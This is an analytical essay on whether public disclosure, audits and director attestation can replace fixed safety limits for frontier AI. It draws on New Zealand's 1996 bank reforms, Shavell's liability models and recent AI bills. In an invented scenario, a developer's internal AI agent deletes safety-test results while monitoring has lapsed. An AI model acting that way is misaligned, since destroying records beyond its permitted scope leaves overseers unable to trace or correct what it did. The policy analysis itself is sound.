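# Public disclosure and director attestation as substitutes for fixed safety limits in AI regulation

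## Fixed limits, and what would replace them

A regulator that wants a company to take less risk can set a fixed limit and act against the company if it exceeds it. The regulator can instead let the company decide how much risk to take, but require it to publish its risks, open its records to an outside examiner, and have its directors or senior officers sign a statement that the risks are under control. Bank supervisors have used both methods. New Zealand went furthest with signed public statements in 1996, according to *A Market Based Approach to Maintaining Systemic Stability* (Mayes, 1997). Legislators now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

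### A bank with 8 of capital

A prudential limit is a fixed, usually numerical bound on risk-taking that a regulator sets in advance. The standard example is the minimum capital requirement for banks. A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes. This is the owners' stake, and it absorbs the first losses when borrowers default. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Risk-based capital requirements*, an international standard on which national regulators model their rules, requires total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets at all times. The figure dates from the committee's first accord, in 1988, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel framework*.

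Suppose a bank has $100 of risk-weighted assets and the required $8 of capital. If it writes off $3 of bad loans, it has $5 of capital against about $97 of assets, a little over 5%. It has broken the rule even though it can still pay everyone it owes. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), such a bank may pay no dividends, must submit within 45 days a plan to restore its capital, and may not grow except as the approved plan allows. The ratio alone triggers these restrictions while the bank still has some capital left, and nobody has to show that the managers were reckless.

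The difficulty is that risk weighting depends on official estimates, which can be wrong. Each asset counts in proportion to its estimated risk. US government bonds count for nothing, most first mortgages for half their value, and most corporate loans for their full value. A bank with 200 of ordinary mortgages therefore has 100 of risk-weighted assets. Before the 2008 crisis, banks held highly rated mortgage securities partly because they offered higher returns than other assets with the same weight, and the losses on them were unexpectedly large. US regulators also set a cruder limit, the leverage ratio, which counts every asset in full and serves as a backstop when the weights are wrong.

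One reason not to let a bank choose its own capital is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. If a government insures deposits or rescues failing banks, depositors have little reason to watch the bank, and its owners keep the gains from risky bets while taxpayers cover any loss beyond the bank's capital.

### Limits for AI

AI has no counterpart as settled as the 8% ratio, but people have proposed several. The simplest is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That cap is severe, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, already took about four times as much. Enforcing a cap also requires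 inspectors who can find the computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips. They expect detection to get harder as dangerous models need less compute.

A regulator could instead forbid the release of a model above some level of capability unless the developer has put named safeguards in place. For instance, a rule might bar companies from selling a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen unless they screen their customers and filter the model's answers. A 2025 US bill comes close to this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a prohibition on deploying a covered model unless the developer complies with a federal evaluation programme. This is not a true capability limit, because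 the prohibition depends on whether the developer takes part in the programme rather than on the result of the evaluation.

The most direct limit would be a maximum tolerated probability of catastrophe. Other industries have them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the UK nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Frontier AI mostly relies on capability levels as a stand-in for risk. The substitution is loose, because what a model can do is only one ingredient of the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm from a given kind of attack as

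expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

and count as AI's contribution the difference between this figure with AI and without it. With invented numbers: if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs $10 million, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, the model adds $100 million a year. Everything then depends on whether anyone knows the inputs. For cyberattacks Anterola and colleagues had to supply many of them by judgement, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too thin to support a number at all.

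### Numbers that are not limits

Most numbers in AI laws are scope thresholds, such as an amount of training compute, which determine which developers a rule covers without restricting what they may do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must assess and mitigate risks and report incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The developer may still train a much larger model. The proposal by Scher and colleagues has both a scope threshold and a fixed limit. A developer needs approval and monitoring to train with more than 10²² operations, and must not train with more than 10²⁴.

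One way to tell a limit from a scope threshold is that raising a limit lets companies take more risk, while raising a scope threshold releases some companies from the rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, accurately calls its own figures "coverage thresholds" and would let an official raise them so that the duties fall only on those whose activities present catastrophic risk.

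Two terms that such laws share depend on figures like these. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, as defined by the law in question. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in both the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, which is already law. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI system. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. These figures determine which risks a developer must write about, but they don't limit how likely such an incident is allowed to be.

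It also matters who sets a limit. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments, and according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies have since published documents naming capability levels that would trigger a pause in deployment or tighter security. These documents, called frontier AI frameworks, describe how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The levels resemble prudential limits, except that the company can rewrite them. Anterola and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An earlier version of its framework listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk and left the exact threshold undecided; version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic kept testing for it, but no result would now oblige the company to add safeguards. Where a law requires a company to publish and follow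 its framework, the limits in it gain some legal force, though the company still chooses them.

### Publishing, examining and signing

Disclosure means publishing specified facts to everyone, which is different from reporting them confidentially to a regulator. AI proposals often mix the two. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of current and upcoming training runs only to government, and sending information about risks and safeguards also to participating developers and independent experts. Neither kind of information would go to the public. Disclosure matters because it allows market discipline, which is pressure on a company from investors, customers, lenders and rivals who react to what they learn about its risks.

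A company can publish statements that are false, or true but selective. An independent audit is meant to catch this by having an outside party examine the company and report whether its statements or practices meet a stated standard. How much the audit shows depends largely on that standard. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every time. The very largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

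Audits also depend on access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public transparency is not enough on its own, since many of the important details are legitimately secret and require expertise to interpret. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they do not think is feasible yet. One way to improve access is to use an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to unreleased models, staff or records.

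An attestation is a statement, signed by named directors or senior officers, that facts are true or that risk systems are adequate and in use. Some laws call it certification. The signature itself is not evidence, but signers who could be fined or sued over a false statement have a reason to ask for proof before they sign. Without an audit, that proof may be only what their subordinates chose to pass on.

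The wording of a signed statement can make it strong or nearly empty. In a positive assurance, the signer states that something was tested and confirmed: "we cut the power to the training cluster on 3 May and every job stopped within a minute." In a negative assurance, the signer states only that nothing wrong came to their attention, which someone who doesn't investigate can truthfully write every year. The same distinction applies to auditors' reports.

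The use outsiders can make of a published statement depends on its public checkability, meaning how far someone outside the company and the regulator can test it with evidence available to them. "The chatbot on our website refuses to give instructions for making nerve agents" is checkable because anyone with an account can try, and one failure to refuse disproves it. "Nobody has copied our unreleased model" is uncheckable because the evidence is in server logs that outsiders can't see. Many statements fall in between. Even in banking, the Congressional Research Service notes, the public can judge a leverage ratio more easily than a risk-weighted one because the public lacks full information on the weight given to each asset.

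### One developer, two years

An invented frontier developer, Larkfield, illustrates how the two systems differ in practice. Larkfield is about to train a new model, and nobody there has noticed two faults in its testing and monitoring. The software for its biology test cuts the model off after ten minutes, so a model that should score 70 scores 40. The system that records what Larkfield's AI agents do on the company's own computers stops recording when traffic is heavy.

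In the first version of the year, Larkfield works under fixed limits. The law caps training at 10²⁷ operations and forbids the release of any model that scores above 60 on the government's biology test unless the developer filters answers and verifies customers' identities. In January Larkfield declares a run of 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors compare the plan with chip and power records and let it go ahead. In April the regulator's laboratory runs the full-length test on the finished model, which scores 70, so Larkfield cannot launch in May as planned. It spends eleven weeks building the filter and the identity checks and launches in July, so no customer has used the model without them.

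Nobody examines the recording system, because no limit covers it. On a busy night in October, an agent deletes a set of safety-test results. Engineers notice four days later and cannot reconstruct what happened. Larkfield has broken no limit, so the regulator cannot penalize it and begins drafting a new rule, which is a slow process.

In the same year under disclosure, audit and attestation, Larkfield may train and release what it likes, but it must publish its framework and test results, hire an auditor every year, and have its directors sign a statement twice a year that the published facts are true and that its risk systems are adequate and in use. It launches in May without the filter, because its published score of 40 is well below the threshold of 60 in its own framework. In June, before signing, one director asks for proof that the company monitors its internal agents. The engineer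 who collects the proof finds gaps in the records. Larkfield repairs the system that week, and no incident occurs in October.

The flaw in the biology test takes longer to find. Customers cannot rerun the test, because Larkfield keeps the questions secret for good reason, and the directors see only a reassuring number. In September the auditor reads the raw transcripts and notices that they all break off at ten minutes. Larkfield repeats the test, gets 70, and adds the filter in October. It also publishes a redacted audit report within the 30 days that the FRONTIER Act would allow. Some customers may leave and investors may complain. But the model has been on sale for five months without the safeguards it needed, and if Larkfield had let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, it could not have recalled them.

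The story depends on several people doing their jobs well. If the government's test had been outdated, the limit would have caught nothing in April. A busier director would have signed in June on a deputy's word, and an auditor with a narrower brief might have confirmed only that Larkfield ran the test its framework described. Three groups in the debate over frontier AI disagree, in large part, about how often real regulators, directors and auditors behave like those in the story. Some would replace fixed limits, because they think people who must publish their risks and sign for them will manage those risks better than a regulator can by setting a number. Others would keep the limits, because a signature or a falling share price may come too late when the harm is catastrophic and falls on people outside the company. A third group would combine disclosure with outside verification, because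 they think published statements can be relied on only where someone independent has the access to test them and the freedom to report what they find.

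## The case for replacing limits with disclosure and attestation

People who would replace fixed limits with disclosure can point to New Zealand, which largely did so for banks. On 1 January 1996 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank and bank supervisor, abolished several of its limits on banks. It instead required every bank to publish its risks each quarter in a statement signed by all its directors.

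The change grew out of an argument inside the Reserve Bank that lasted several years. Don Brash became governor in 1988, soon after a share-market crash and a collapse in commercial property had left several banks in severe difficulty, including the state-owned Bank of New Zealand. Brash (2012), in *Some background comments on the New Zealand approach to banking supervision*, recalled that the supervisors on his staff wanted stricter rules, including a ceiling on lending to any one customer, and monthly instead of quarterly reports. The economists on his staff thought publicity would restrain bankers better than rules would, and they mostly won the argument.

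### What banks published

Each quarter a bank had to produce two documents. The Key Information Summary, two to four pages long and displayed in every branch, gave the bank's credit rating, capital ratios, profitability, asset quality and largest exposures. The General Disclosure Statement gave analysts the detail, and the four half-yearly examples Mayes measured ran from 41 to 66 pages. The Reserve Bank did not expect many depositors to read them. In a 1997 speech, *Banking soundness and the role of the market*, Brash explained that the system relied on journalists, analysts, investment advisers, large creditors and rival banks.

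Banks had to report their peak exposures during the period as well as those on the last day. A bank that reports only the last day can reduce its exposures just for that day. The National Bank of New Zealand, then a subsidiary of Lloyds, reported interest-rate exposure of 4.3% of its equity at the end of 1996. Its peak that year was 11.6%. Banks also had to calculate this kind of risk for their whole business, whereas the international standard covered only their trading.

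According to the New Zealand Gazette's *Banking Disclosure Regulations*, the official notice of the rules, the year-end statement needed a full external audit, but the half-year statement needed only a limited review. Such a review normally gives negative assurance, meaning the auditor reports only that it found nothing to suggest the statement was wrong. The other two quarterly statements needed no audit.

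### What directors signed

Every director, including non-executives, had to sign or authorise someone in writing to sign for them. Mayes reprints the National Bank's statement for the first quarter of 1997, which has fourteen names under it. The directors stated that "after due enquiry by them" they believed that the document contained everything the law required, that the bank met the Reserve Bank's conditions, that its lending to related parties did not harm it, that it had adequate systems for controlling its material risks and was applying them properly, and that nothing in the document was false or misleading. This is stronger than negative assurance because the directors had to make enquiries, but it is still a declaration of belief and doesn't report the result of any test.

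The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Amendment Act 1995* set the penalties. A director who signed a false or misleading statement faced up to three years in prison or a fine of up to NZ$25,000, and the bank faced a fine of up to NZ$100,000. Directors were also personally liable, without limit, to people who relied on the false information when buying the bank's debt and lost money as a result. Mayes counts deposits as debt for this purpose.

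These penalties applied to false statements, so a director committed no offence simply by overseeing bad lending. The Act also gave directors a defence if they could prove that they believed the information and had reasonable grounds to do so. Some banks had feared that nobody would agree to be a director under such a law. Brash told Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce (1998) that his legal advice was that directors were "reasonably safe" if they could show they had acted carefully and had a proper process for checking the data.

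### Which limits went and which stayed

In *A new approach to banking supervision*, a speech from the regime's first year, Brash said that disclosure had "obviated the need" for several kinds of regulation. His two speeches and Mayes's paper together show what changed.

| Subject | Before 1996 | From 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to one customer | Limit | No limit; banks publish how many large exposures they have, by size |
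| Open foreign-exchange positions | Limit | No limit; banks publish the exposure |
| Internal controls | Reserve Bank guidelines, checked by external auditors | No guidelines; directors attest that systems are adequate and in use |
| Regular reports on finances and risks | Private, to the Reserve Bank | Public, every quarter |
| Capital | At least 8% of risk-weighted assets | Same limit, with the ratio published |
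| Lending to related parties | Limit | Limit kept, with the exposure published |

An open foreign-exchange position is a mismatch between what a bank owns and what it owes in a foreign currency. A bank that owes US$100 million and holds US$60 million of dollar assets loses money if the dollar rises.

The rule on lending to one customer shows how much freedom banks gained. Brash told the Canadian senators that some countries capped such lending at 25% of a bank's capital. In early 1997 New Zealand's National Bank reported an exposure to another bank of at least 60% of its equity. A 25% cap that covered lending between banks would probably have forbidden that exposure. The National Bank only had to publish it, without naming the other bank.

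New Zealand never tested whether disclosure could replace a capital limit, because the Reserve Bank kept the 8% capital ratio even though it thought the ratio unnecessary. In a 1995 policy paper that Mayes quotes, it argued that disclosure alone should lead banks to hold at least that much, but that keeping the requirement brought "international credibility" at little or no extra cost. Brash later said that without the rule, New Zealand's banks would have become international pariahs. A bank that fell below 8% had to publish a plan for restoring its capital and could not pay its shareholders anything until it had done so. If its core capital, mostly shareholders' money, fell below 3%, it also had to stop increasing its lending.

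A bank's total lending to related parties, such as its owner, could not exceed 75% of its core capital, and its lending to related parties that were not banks could not exceed 15%. With $100 million of core capital, a bank could lend its parent bank and sister companies $75 million, of which at most $15 million could go to companies that weren't banks. Owners who control a bank may be tempted to use it as a source of cheap loans, and the Reserve Bank did not rely on market discipline to prevent this.

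Brash liked to illustrate the power of publicity with a story about this rule. He told the senators that a European bank's subsidiary had lent its parent more than the whole of its shareholders' funds in New Zealand. Under the old system, the subsidiary would have apologised in private and the Reserve Bank would have "growled". Now it had to tell everyone, which infuriated rival banks with money on deposit there. In 2012 Brash, working from memory, said the bank was Bankers Trust, an American bank, but his earlier version closely matches the National Bank's own statement, which records that lending to related parties reached 121% of core capital over a weekend in February 1996. In either version, publicity worked alongside a limit. The 75% cap made the breach obvious, so nobody had to argue about how much lending to a parent was too much.

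The Reserve Bank let banks use their own limits for market risk, meaning losses from changes in interest rates, exchange rates or share prices. Under an amendment in the New Zealand Gazette's *Financial Regulation Amendments* (1996), a bank could either calculate its exposure by an official method or publish its own internal limit. The parallel rule for the shorter quarterly statements, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Banking Regulation Amendment*, let a bank publish its limit only if it had not materially exceeded that limit during the quarter. For example, a bank that set itself a maximum exposure of $50 million and never went above $40 million could publish the $50 million figure. Readers would learn the most risk the bank allowed itself, but not its actual exposure.

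New Zealand replaced some limits on banks, kept others and let banks set a few of their own. *Public Standards and Private Monitoring* (Grimes, 1996) described this as returning supervision largely to the private sector, while the Reserve Bank still set minimum standards.

### Does close supervision encourage risk?

Brash worried mainly about the cost to taxpayers. Before 1996 the Reserve Bank collected confidential figures from banks and set many of their limits. He told the senators that if a bank failed, depositors could argue that the government should compensate them because the supervisor had known about the problem, they had not, and the bank had followed the supervisor's rules. On this view, close supervision creates moral hazard among depositors, much as deposit insurance does.

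Directors may relax too. At a dinner in 1992, Brash sat beside a former British Treasury official who had just joined the board of a large bank. The man had always thought banking was about measuring and pricing risk, and was relieved to discover that as a director he only had to worry about complying with the Bank of England's rules.

Mayes also objects to numerical limits in particular. A limit low enough to restrain risk in all normal conditions will block some sound business. If the limit is high enough to stop only reckless behaviour, banks may treat anything below it as approved. A bank that would have chosen to stop at 10% of its capital might take a 25% ceiling as permission to go to 20%.

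This is plausible, but the evidence for it mostly concerns guarantees. Mayes quotes an OECD report that attributes reckless property lending to deposit insurance and to the belief that governments will rescue large banks. Abolishing limits does not end that belief. Mayes accepted that even in New Zealand, which had no deposit insurance, people would go on expecting some kind of safety net, however firmly officials denied it. If people still expect a rescue, removing a limit removes a restraint on the risk-taking that this expectation encourages.

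A bank with no hope of rescue might also take too much risk, because its failure harms other banks and the wider economy as well as its owners. In his 2017 speech *Banking regulation*, Spencer, then the Reserve Bank's head of financial stability, called this harm to others the main source of market failure in banking. He still wanted to rely heavily on directors and markets, but accepted that in some areas "incentives alone are insufficient".

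### Do supervisors lag behind?

Mayes argued that supervisors can gather more information and spend more money, but that bankers who want to run excessive risks will tend to stay ahead of them. Brash thought that inspections gave only a snapshot, since a bank's position can change within days. He also believed that most bank failures since the Second World War came from fraud by employees or sudden falls in asset prices, and that conventional supervisors had not handled either well. His amendments were before Parliament when Barings, a British bank, collapsed, and a parliamentary committee asked him whether the new system would have prevented it. He said he couldn't promise that, but that Barings had failed under the conventional system.

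Published statements were also snapshots, as Brash conceded, and often older ones, because banks had up to three months to publish their year-end and half-year figures. He argued that publication at least gives managers a reason to run the bank well between snapshots, and doubted that private reporting does.

That reply works for risks the managers can see. It is weaker for a property crash, which Brash himself said even well-informed people often fail to anticipate. Directors would sign in good faith the month before the crash, and their reasonable belief would protect them from prosecution. Capital absorbs losses even when nobody foresaw them.

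The argument is more convincing against detailed rules about how to manage risk. Some New Zealand banks took deposits and made home loans, while others had elaborate trading operations. Brash recalled that the Reserve Bank first assumed it should specify each bank's control systems, then realised that no single system would suit them all. It instead asked directors to attest that their own bank's system was appropriate.

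### Can outsiders check only the procedures?

Supervisors can easily find out whether a bank has adopted a required procedure. According to Mayes, they find it very hard to tell how well staff follow the procedure, and whether the bank is fulfilling the procedure's purpose or only its wording. For example, a credit committee may meet every week and keep full minutes but still approve every loan the chief executive wants. The Reserve Bank's solution was to give insiders a personal reason to find out whether procedures were serving their purpose.

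Brash later experienced this himself as a director of ANZ National, the country's largest bank. No director could check every number in a disclosure statement. Because of the threat they faced, the directors signed only after the head of every division, the internal auditor, the chief financial officer and the chief executive had each attested to the figures and the control systems.

But a part-time director is also partly an outsider and, like a supervisor, can mistake a carefully followed procedure for one that works. The chain of signatures is itself a procedure, and staff may sign without checking. One bank's chief executive flew in to protest that "bank directors understand absolutely nothing about banking". Brash thought this unfair to many directors but uncomfortably true of some, and told him to find directors who did understand it.

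When the Reserve Bank introduced the attestations, it also dropped its requirement that external auditors examine banks' control systems. Under the new rules, a bank had to say whether anyone outside the group had reviewed its risk management, but the rules did not require a review. A director's signature may help if the problem is that outsiders see too little, but that does not justify ending outside reviews, since an auditor's questions may prompt a director to ask some.

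### Who should hold the information?

Under the old system, only the Reserve Bank regularly saw detailed figures on every bank's risks. Brash wanted to end this monopoly so that creditors and rivals could react to bad news themselves, and because a government that knew no more than the public would find it easier to refuse a bailout. The Reserve Bank even discouraged banks from giving it information that they did not publish.

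Disclosing a bank's temporary trouble can cause the bank to fail, because depositors may withdraw their money. A supervisor who learned of the trouble privately could give the bank time to recover. Mayes and Brash both replied that secrecy is also dangerous, because rumours can hurt sound banks too. A bank that must soon publish a loss also has a reason to prepare a remedy and announce the two together. Even so, Brash advised against introducing a disclosure system while banks were fragile.

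Publishing information ends a monopoly on it only if others use it. Mayes noted that hardly anyone beyond the media and banks' trading partners had asked for the full statements. In 1998 Brash admitted to the senators that newspapers did little to compare banks, partly because readers assumed that the banks' large foreign owners would support them. He also acknowledged that New Zealand was a poor test case because nearly all its banks were foreign-owned, which made the risk of failure low under any system. The country's later record adds to these doubts. But the early years do show that banks can publish far more than they had wanted to without obvious harm to their business.

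### The argument for AI

The AI version of the argument rests more on ignorance about the risks than on moral hazard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear exactly what companies must do, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting with principles, on the assumption that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

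*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a company-wide version of the case. It proposes covering companies, using a trigger such as spending on AI research and development, rather than models above a compute threshold. Training compute is now a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how it protects its models from theft or uses them internally before release. Brash's directors similarly signed for the bank's systems as a whole and did not have to certify each loan.

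*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the state's governor convened after vetoing an AI safety bill, argues for transparency. Companies know much more about their models than legislators do, so the report recommends requiring them to publish information about their safety practices. One of its historical examples is the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about the harms of smoking.

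These works all pair disclosure and attestation with supervision. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to monitor closely how companies apply the principles, and expect more specific rules to follow as knowledge improves. The California report also recommends outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. The works support postponing fixed limits rather than replacing them permanently.

### How far banks are a guide

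The comparison with banks holds best for internal practices. AI developers, like banks, differ in what they build and how they use it, and their own staff are the first to know when a safeguard isn't working. A rule like the one for banks' peak exposures could also be useful for AI, with a developer publishing the worst result from all its tests of a model, not only the result on the day of release. The limits that banks set themselves for market risk resemble the capability levels in frontier AI frameworks, except that a New Zealand bank could not rely on its own limit in a quarter when it had materially exceeded it.

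The argument holds much less well for measurement. After New Zealand dropped some limits, its banks still reported capital by the same formula, followed legally binding accounting standards and had an official method for calculating market risk. Without these, nobody could have compared one bank with another. If the science of AI risk is too young to support a fixed limit, it may also be too young to support disclosures that outsiders can compare. If a regulator cannot say which score on a biology test is dangerous, investors and customers have to guess what a published score means. Advocates of disclosure can answer that common measures develop through publication, and that a mistaken disclosure rule does less damage than a mistaken cap. Those are good reasons to begin with disclosure, but they give less assurance that disclosure will control the risk while those measures develop.

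Market discipline also needs people with a reason to act. *The importance of market discipline in the Reserve Bank's prudential regime* (O'Connor-Close and Austin, 2016) lists three conditions: people must have useful information and be able to process it, have an incentive to monitor the company, and have a way to put pressure on it. A bank's creditors can meet all three, since they stand to lose their money and can withdraw it or charge more interest. But the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have dealt with the developer, and its customers and investors could read an accurate warning and stay, because most of the harm would fall on someone else.

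Liability modelled on the New Zealand Act would not fill this gap. The Act compensated people who had bought a bank's debt in reliance on a false statement. The nearest equivalent for AI would compensate investors whom a developer had misled, but not bystanders who had never read the statement. Legislators could extend liability to bystanders, but a catastrophe might cost more than the company could pay.

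New Zealand's Reserve Bank also had a way to limit the damage if disclosure failed. It could recommend that the government place an insolvent bank under a statutory manager, who could suspend payments and keep the bank's troubles from spreading through the financial system. A regulator could take control of an AI developer in a similar way, but it could not recover a model that others had already copied.

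## The case for keeping fixed limits

The main argument for fixed limits is that a company has too little reason to prevent a harm larger than it could pay for, even if it discloses the danger accurately and its directors attest to the disclosure. This argument comes from the economics of accidents. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares making people pay for harm after they cause it with regulating their conduct in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

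### What a company stands to lose

Shavell set out the mathematics in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends an amount x on precautions, and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. If an accident would cause harm h, society is best off when the company minimises

x + p(x) × h.

The company itself minimises

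x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of the company's assets. The two sums match only if the company is certain to be sued and can pay in full. Otherwise it spends too little.

Suppose an AI developer worth $200 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, and safeguards costing $5 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by 0.8% of $2 trillion, or $16 billion a year, for a net benefit to society of $11 billion. But the company cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth. Even if victims are certain to sue, the safeguards would reduce its expected losses by only 0.8% of $200 billion, or $1.6 billion a year, so liability alone would not give it enough reason to spend $5 billion.

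Publishing these numbers would not change the result. Shareholders can lose at most what they invested, and nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other people. Shareholders who understood the risk perfectly and cared only about money would therefore also vote to save the $5 billion.

A director has much less at stake than the company. Suppose a director owns 0.01% of the developer, worth $20 million, and has another $10 million in savings, under a law that makes directors pay personally for any harm. Her share of the cost of the safeguards is $500,000 a year, but they reduce her expected loss by only 0.8% of $30 million, or $240,000. She might fear prison more than bankruptcy, but under a law like New Zealand's she would commit no offence by signing an accurate statement that the company ran a 1% risk of catastrophe.

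The result in this example depends heavily on the company's value. Any developer worth more than $625 billion would benefit from buying these safeguards, and the most valuable AI developers have already passed that figure. One worth $1.75 trillion would save $14 billion a year. But if the possible harm were $20 trillion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $160 billion a year to society and still only $14 billion to the company. Much of a developer's market value also reflects the future profits investors expect. Those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe, leaving victims less to collect than the share price had suggested.

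The chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens the incentive further. Shavell points out that some harms are hard to trace, some appear only after many years, and some are spread so thinly that no victim finds it worthwhile to sue. If an attacker used an AI model to help make a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model it was. With a 30% chance of a lawsuit, even the $1.75 trillion developer would save just $4.2 billion by preventing the original $2 trillion harm, so it would not buy the safeguards.

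### What the company knows, and what rules cost

Shavell's other two factors usually favour liability. A company tends to know its own risks better than a regulator does. A regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which demands too much of the safest and too little of the most dangerous. Courts also act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must check companies that would never have caused harm. Shavell (2012) returned to this second point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*.

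Developers' better information about risks and the savings from enforcing only after an accident are both smaller advantages than usual for frontier AI. Governments have classified intelligence about possible attackers that developers lack. There are also few companies to check, which limits the cost of enforcing rules in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to deal with only five to ten large companies, which might carry out frontier training runs once or twice a year. Saving money by delaying enforcement is also not worthwhile if the accident is a catastrophe.

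In Shavell's model, it is usually best to combine a fixed rule with liability, so that the rule sets a minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. But if companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, or are unlikely to be sued, none of them goes above the minimum and liability adds nothing. This can happen well short of catastrophe, as in one of his examples, where the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. When companies have $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone works better than a fixed standard alone. When they have $60,000 and a 50% chance, the fixed standard works better, and adding liability to it makes no difference.

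Shavell's model supports compulsory precautions more than it supports numerical limits in particular. Its "regulatory standard" can be any required level of care, so a law that made every developer pay for a thorough audit would also count. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

Nuclear accidents can cause more damage than operators can pay for. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the damage from an accident. Even so, they recommend better documentation and governance for AI rather than fixed limits, partly because serious safety problems persisted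 in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance with procedures.

### Permanent harm and competition

Liability and market discipline work partly by making other companies more careful after one suffers for its mistake. Learning this way is tolerable for faulty toasters, but a pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system might leave no chance to apply the lesson. The danger can also begin before release. Belfield argues that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that someone may steal the model before safeguards are in place. He wrote that in 2024 no AI company met a security standard that would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees.

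Competition may discourage companies from taking precautions they would otherwise take. Suppose two developers would each willingly spend $5 billion on safeguards if the other did too, but a developer that did so alone would launch three months late and lose $8 billion in sales. Neither wants to go first, and publishing their safety plans may make both more reluctant by showing each that the other is not delaying its launch. A limit that binds both developers solves this problem because neither has to act alone.

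A national limit does not bind foreign rivals. If American developers stop and Chinese ones continue, the world may not be much safer. Supporters of limits therefore usually want international agreements as well, backed by export controls on AI chips.

### Who wants limits on AI

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, developers would need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who recklessly broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation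 to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The ban limits capability, so its scope depends heavily on how the law defines superintelligence. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By the launch, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the wording covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Dropping "match" and replacing "a broad range of tasks" with "most domains" could exempt many systems. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as a domain and how many there are.

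The bill would also ban systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw products already in use. This objection is strong if the sponsors want to stop only future systems. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI), but Reason notes that the original bill uses that term only once and never defines it.

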